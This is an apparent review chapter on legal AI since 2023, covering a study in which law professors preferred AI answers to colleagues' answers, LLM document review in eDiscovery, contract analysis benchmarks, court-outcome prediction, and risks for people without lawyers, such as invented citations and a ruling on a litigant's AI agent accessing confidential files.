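LegalBench fills only part of the gap the chapter described. Guha and colleagues included only questions with an objectively correct answer, and they note that the benchmark cannot measure reasoning where "reasonable minds may differ". This excludes most arguments about whether somebody took reasonable care.

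Such questions are hard to put in a benchmark because experts disagree about the answers. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), when 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was .58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Law professors judge the answers

Nyarko's group at Stanford avoided the need for an answer key by asking professors which of two answers they preferred. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about a case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine and ten about policy. The other ten were hypotheticals about how the law applies to a new situation, like the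 chapter's question about the late Toyota.

Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. They were supposed to spend no more than about three minutes on each and do no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to keep to the length of a typical professor's answer. In August 2025, the professors compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 comparisons.

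The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and each of the 16 did so in at least 56% of comparisons. Only the best professor did about as well as the two AI systems, winning 51% of comparisons with them. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to a student's learning, although one colleague's answers were flagged almost 40% of the time.

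Gemini's lead was almost as large on hypotheticals, where it won 74% of comparisons, as on questions about cases and statutes, where it won 77%. The lead should have shrunk more on the hypotheticals if LLMs could recall law but not reason with it. Salinas and colleagues also found no significant difference for questions that, according to the professors who wrote them, depended on a vague standard. This is the best evidence so far against the chapter's view of vague standards, though it comes from a small number of questions.

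Writing style may explain part of the professors' preference for the AI's answers. Salinas and colleagues measured features such as length, structure, clarity and confidence of tone, and found that longer answers tended to win. But the AI won more often than these features predicted, so the content probably mattered too. Nyarko said in an interview, which Stanford Law School published as *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, that his impression was that the AI's answers were more complete and covered more exceptions.

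The study's design may have exaggerated the advantage in completeness. A professor with three minutes and no books will leave things out, while a lawyer preparing a case has more time and can look things up. The questions were also short and came with the facts already sorted, whereas a lawyer in a real dispute has to find the facts and argue against someone who contests them. The professors were choosing an explanation for a student, and nobody checked whether a court would have agreed with it.

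The panel was also small. The researchers invited 60 professors, and 16 took part. Professors from the highest-ranked law schools were overrepresented. Nyarko says in the interview that his colleague Lisa Ouellette had earlier tested AI tutors in intellectual property law and got weaker results.

A published commentary, *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, accepts the main result but questions what the preference rewards. It argues that law depends on disagreement, and that a model that reliably gives the profession's standard answer could make legal teaching more uniform. It also notes that a good teacher sometimes withholds a clean answer so that the student has to work for it. Salinas and colleagues did not measure whether students learn more from the AI's answers, and they call for trials that would.

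To include newer models, Salinas and colleagues used another LLM, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and placed every AI system above the professors. It also rated Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly higher when the model reasoned before answering, which fits the results on SARA.

LLMs can be poor judges of legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam much higher marks than the human examiners did. But Salinas and colleagues checked that Maverick usually agreed with the majority of their professors, so its broad ranking of the models is believable. The exact order of the newest models is less certain, because no professor compared those models' answers.

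### What Nyarko says now

In the Stanford Law School interview *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Nyarko said his team was "frankly surprised by the magnitude of the results". He had expected the AI to rank in the top third. When he gave his own students an AI tutor in autumn 2024, his team had to monitor every conversation and correct the mistakes, which were not rare. He does not recommend that law schools adopt AI tutors wholesale, but thinks that "blanket skepticism may be equally unwarranted".

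In the interview, Nyarko also comes close to revising the 2023 forecast, although he does not mention the chapter. Asked what lawyers will turn out to have got wrong about AI, he questions the idea that judgment is for humans and structured tasks are for LLMs, a division much like the one the chapter drew between hard and easy tasks. He thinks models have better judgment than people often give them credit for, and that some of what lawyers call judgment can become a structured process that an LLM handles well.

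Nyarko still holds the chapter's view that expert guidance is important. His team asked Claude Opus to draft the documents for a venture capital investment from a short list of agreed terms. The drafts looked fine to him, but a colleague who specialises in such deals called one "total trash". The team then spent about a week building a process around a set of standard model documents, and several specialists judged the new drafts to be of high quality. Nyarko calls this evidence anecdotal. He concludes that LLMs can do very complex legal work if somebody breaks it into small enough pieces. He also warns people who file their own lawsuits with AI that, to a trained lawyer, "the default output is just not that great".

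## Document review, contracts, case prediction and access to lawyers since 2023

Frankenreiter and Nyarko discussed the obstacles to automating legal work that starts with thousands of emails, a long contract or a client's confused account of a dispute. Some of these obstacles have shrunk much more than others since 2023.

### Document review

Frankenreiter and Nyarko expected software to sort documents well once lawyers had labelled a sample. LLMs offer a way to skip the labelling. For a large review, senior lawyers already write the reviewing lawyers a protocol, sometimes dozens of pages long, defining what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar* was the first study to use such a protocol to prompt an LLM, GPT-4, in a live legal matter.

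Recall and precision matter for either method. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the method finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Low recall means the other side doesn't get documents it is entitled to, while low precision means somebody has to read many irrelevant ones.

The law firm Redgrave LLP compared the two methods in 2026 on about 45,000 public documents from the opioid industry. It deliberately used a hard definition of relevance, under which a document had to contain evidence about whether somebody had complied with US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. In one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, an LLM tool from the company Relativity. In the other, 24 people labelled documents while a Relativity classifier learned from their labels and selected the next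 documents for them to read. An expert separately labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

In the expert's sample, aiR selected about 224 documents and found 64 of the 73 that the expert judged relevant (88% recall and 29% precision). The team selected about 120 and found 47 (64% recall and 39% precision). According to the legal technology analyst Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, the aiR review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time and the team's review took 1,123 hours.

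Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that these figures are not comparable, because the team read every document the classifier selected and rejected many of them, while nobody checked aiR's selections. They used the same data to calculate recall for both tools with and without the human check.

| | Recall of aiR | Recall of Relativity's classifier |
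|---|---|---|
| The team checks the selected documents | 59.5% | 64% |
| Nobody checks them | 88% | 97% |

So most of the original gap came from the team rather than the classifier. The team had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant.

The classifier reached 97% only after putting forward 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, which makes the figure less impressive. Cormack and Grossman's own S-CAL method, published in 2016, is a more useful comparison. They trained it on the team's labels for 2,000 documents, and it roughly matched aiR on recall and precision. At the team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take perhaps 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 for aiR, so aiR's advantage here is that it saves labour.

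S-CAL's performance also supports the chapter's explanation of why document review is easy to automate. Even with such a difficult definition of relevance, a ten-year-old method could reproduce the reviewers' judgments from their labels, without legal reasoning.

The expert's judgments were an imperfect benchmark. When the researchers showed him aiR's reasons for selecting documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed his mind about ten and moved six more to "borderline", out of 151 close calls. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether his new judgments were right or he had merely been persuaded. Such disagreement is normal. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, two professional reviewers both marked relevant only 16–35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant.

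In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. Measured against human reviewers' labels, it had 89% recall and 85% precision, but it was less consistent at identifying which specific issues a document concerned. The chapter's main example is privilege. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) describes earlier work on a privilege that protects the US government's internal deliberations. In that work, ChatGPT gave promising explanations but classified text no better than traditional methods.

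Courts have begun to accept document review by LLMs. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) warned that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents to hand over. On 30 June 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California rejected several objections to LinkedIn's plan to use aiR. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) explains that the court applied the same principles as for older review software. It also held that one side cannot demand details of the other's review process, such as error rates, without evidence of a specific problem.

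The opioid study shows a risk in that rule. The team's standard quality check indicated that the team had found 100% of the relevant documents, when the true figure was 64%. The check could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. A company could therefore honestly report that it had found nearly all the relevant documents after missing a third of them, and its opponent would struggle to find evidence to challenge the claim.

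### Contracts

Frankenreiter and Nyarko saw length as the first of two obstacles to processing legal documents. BERT could read only 512 tokens at a time, so users had to cut long contracts into pieces. Large pieces need more training data and computing power, while small ones may leave out necessary context. No single size works, because a clause that chooses a court may be one sentence in one contract and several paragraphs in another.

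Frankenreiter and Nyarko write in the chapter's main text that the computation BERT needs grows exponentially with the length of a document, but they give the correct rate, which is quadratic, in a footnote. BERT compares every token with every other, so *n* tokens take about *n*² comparisons. A contract 100 times as long as BERT's limit would need 10,000 times as many comparisons as a text at the limit. Better hardware and software can eventually handle this. If the computation instead doubled with every extra token, no computer could process even a few pages.

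Length is now a much smaller problem. For Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, 19 LLMs read whole contracts of up to 301,000 characters and looked for 41 types of clause. The test came from CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that the Atticus Project published with expert labels. The best score was 0.64 on F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is 1 for a perfect result and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. A score of 0.64 is mediocre, but the test was strict, since the model had to quote the whole passage the annotators had marked. These models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

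*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports a test of six models on 119 commercial contracts, mostly filed in 2026. The researchers hid one clause in each contract and asked the models to identify it. The models succeeded 87% of the time, and their accuracy did not depend on the contract's length. They did worse on terms that the parties are likely to have negotiated individually, such as indemnification provisions, where they got 61% right.

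The second obstacle was the structure of legal texts, because a program that reads one passage at a time can miss definitions and exceptions that appear elsewhere. A merger agreement may define "material adverse event" near the beginning and use the phrase throughout. A statute may borrow a definition from another statute, or define a word for a whole chapter and then make an exception in one section.

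Language models still make errors when definitions are missing. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a distribution agreement in which one clause defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A and another requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly when given the definition, but without it wrongly concluded that the distributor also had to report misuse of a similar name not on the list.

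Across 1,500 multiple-choice questions about CUAD contracts, adding the definition reduced GPT-5.6-terra's error rate from 21% to 16%. It fixed 163 errors but introduced 83 new ones. Wu and Xiao deliberately included many hard questions, and they estimate that the error rate without definitions would be about 13% across their full set. Some of the errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which a model drafted. Two other models checked 20 of the contract answers, and both agreed with only 13 of them.

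The problem is common because legal software often searches a contract for relevant passages and gives the model only those. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, the retrieved passages included the necessary definition only 29–44% of the time.

Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), in *Inject or Navigate?*, compared giving a model retrieved passages with giving it all the documents. They work for Syntheia, a company that sells document indexes to lawyers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 18 questions about six transactional documents, and another LLM compared its answers with verified ones. Retrieved passages did as well as the full text on 16 questions while using about a seventeenth of the tokens. They did worse on two questions about provisions that depended on several cross-referenced clauses. When the model could instead use an index that listed the definitions and cross-references, it tied with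 the full text on all 18.

Eighteen questions are too few to establish how reliable the index is, and a tie can mean that both answers were wrong. Still, the result suggests that ordinary software could get around the problem by recording which clause refers to which, so the LLM does not have to work out the structure each time.

Checking a contract for faults in its structure seems harder. *Thomson* (2026) includes results on ContractScrub, the developer's own test for mistakes such as wrong cross-references and undefined terms. Extra training raised the score of the developer's large model from 40.9 to 56.3, while the same model scored 85.7 on a broader test of legal tasks.

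Frankenreiter and Nyarko also thought CUAD's 510 contracts were too few to represent commercial contracts in general. They noted that law firms have better collections but little reason to share them. The small sample is still a weakness of the evidence, since Liu and colleagues relied on CUAD, as did Wu and Xiao. CUAD's contracts, like the 119 newer ones, come from filings with the US securities regulator, so private agreements are missing.

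*From Data Room to Report* (2026) is a small study of private documents, covering 149 files from two German company acquisitions. An expert checked 41 pieces of information that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini had extracted and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but a system with an error rate of 7% would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 41 right.

### Outcome prediction

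By 2023, some researchers had reported F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8 for predicting court decisions. Frankenreiter and Nyarko discounted these scores because the programs had read published opinions or documents from late in the case. A judge usually writes an opinion after deciding who wins, and may emphasise the facts that support the result. A client deciding whether to sue does not yet have these documents. Early accounts of disputes would be better data, but hardly anyone collects them systematically.

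Frankenreiter and Nyarko identified a selection problem in case prediction, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose that 100 tenants have disputes with their landlords. In 80 of the disputes, the law is clear and the two sides settle. The other 20 are close and go to trial, and tenants win half of them. A program trained on those 20 will give tenants about a 50% chance of winning, whatever the facts. It will give the same odds to a tenant whose case is so strong that any competent lawyer would be confident of winning.

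LLMs may suffer less from this problem, because they also learn from statutes, textbooks and legal advice that cover easy cases. But the selection problem also affects testing. No court decided the 80 clear disputes, so a researcher who checks predictions against court decisions can test only the other 20.

Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, tried to predict outcomes from information closer to what is known before a decision. They gave GPT-3.5 only selected parts of Indian Supreme Court judgments, such as the facts or the lawyers' arguments, and asked it to predict whether the appeal would succeed.

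| What GPT-3.5 received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Facts | 0.695 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 0.696 |
| The above and the lower court's ruling | 0.717 |
| The above and the lawyers' arguments | 0.737 |

Asking the model to think step by step raised the last score only to 0.740. Statutes and precedents made almost no difference for GPT-3.5, although Nigam and colleagues conclude that they significantly improve predictions. The lower court's ruling and the arguments helped more, but neither is available to someone still deciding whether to start a case.

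The chapter's objection still applies to the study, because the facts came from the judges' own final judgments. The judgments date from 1947 to April 2020 and are on a public website, so GPT-3.5 may have been trained on some of them. A fairer test would use documents written before the decision, in cases decided after the model's training ended. Newer models reason much better than GPT-3.5, but using one would not fix either flaw.

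Even a perfect legal reasoner might predict case outcomes poorly, because it would also have to guess which witnesses the court will believe, what evidence will emerge and when one side will run out of money. Progress on legal reasoning tests since 2023 is therefore only indirect evidence about how well AI can predict outcomes.

### People without lawyers

Frankenreiter and Nyarko thought NLP would be particularly important for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Software for these people has to pick out the legally relevant facts from a problem described in everyday language and explain the result in words they understand. Frankenreiter and Nyarko considered open-ended conversation particularly challenging, because a program has to work out what the user wants, identify the people and things involved, and analyse the sentences. They suggested that a fixed questionnaire, like those in tax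 software, would often be more feasible.

General-purpose LLMs have largely removed the language barrier, since anyone can now describe a dispute to a chatbot and get a fluent reply. But a questionnaire also makes people supply the facts that matter. For instance, a form with one box for filing status prevents a couple from saying they filed both jointly and separately, a contradiction that reasoning models often passed over in Sadowski and Chudziak's tests. A lawyer would ask which was true, but a person without a lawyer may never learn of the contradiction.

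Chatbots also invent citations, which are especially risky for people without lawyers. Legal citations have a regular form (party names, volume, page and year), so a model trained to predict likely text can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. The survey *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists spurious citations among the main problems with legal LLMs. It also cites error rates of up to 58% for systems that answer legal questions across jurisdictions, although that figure comes from older models.

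Frankenreiter and Nyarko described paywalls around legal texts as an obstacle for developers who need training data. The paywalls also make it harder for people who represent themselves to find out whether a chatbot has made up a case, because many of them have no subscription to the commercial databases that lawyers use to check citations.

It is hard to measure whether LLMs help people who represent themselves in court. If LLMs encourage people with weak claims to sue, the share of self-represented people who win could fall even while LLMs help many others enforce their rights. A study would have to compare people with similar disputes, including those who never file a claim, rather than just count wins among AI-assisted filings.

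AI agents, which can open files and carry out tasks on a user's computer, create further risks. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports on Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb. Tillman gave Codex, an OpenAI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report.

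A court order in the case required written certification of safeguards for deletion, access and security before anyone used AI tools on such files. Tillman argued that he had never uploaded anything, because the files stayed on his own drive. On 2 December 2026, the judge ruled that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them to it, and that Tillman had violated the order.
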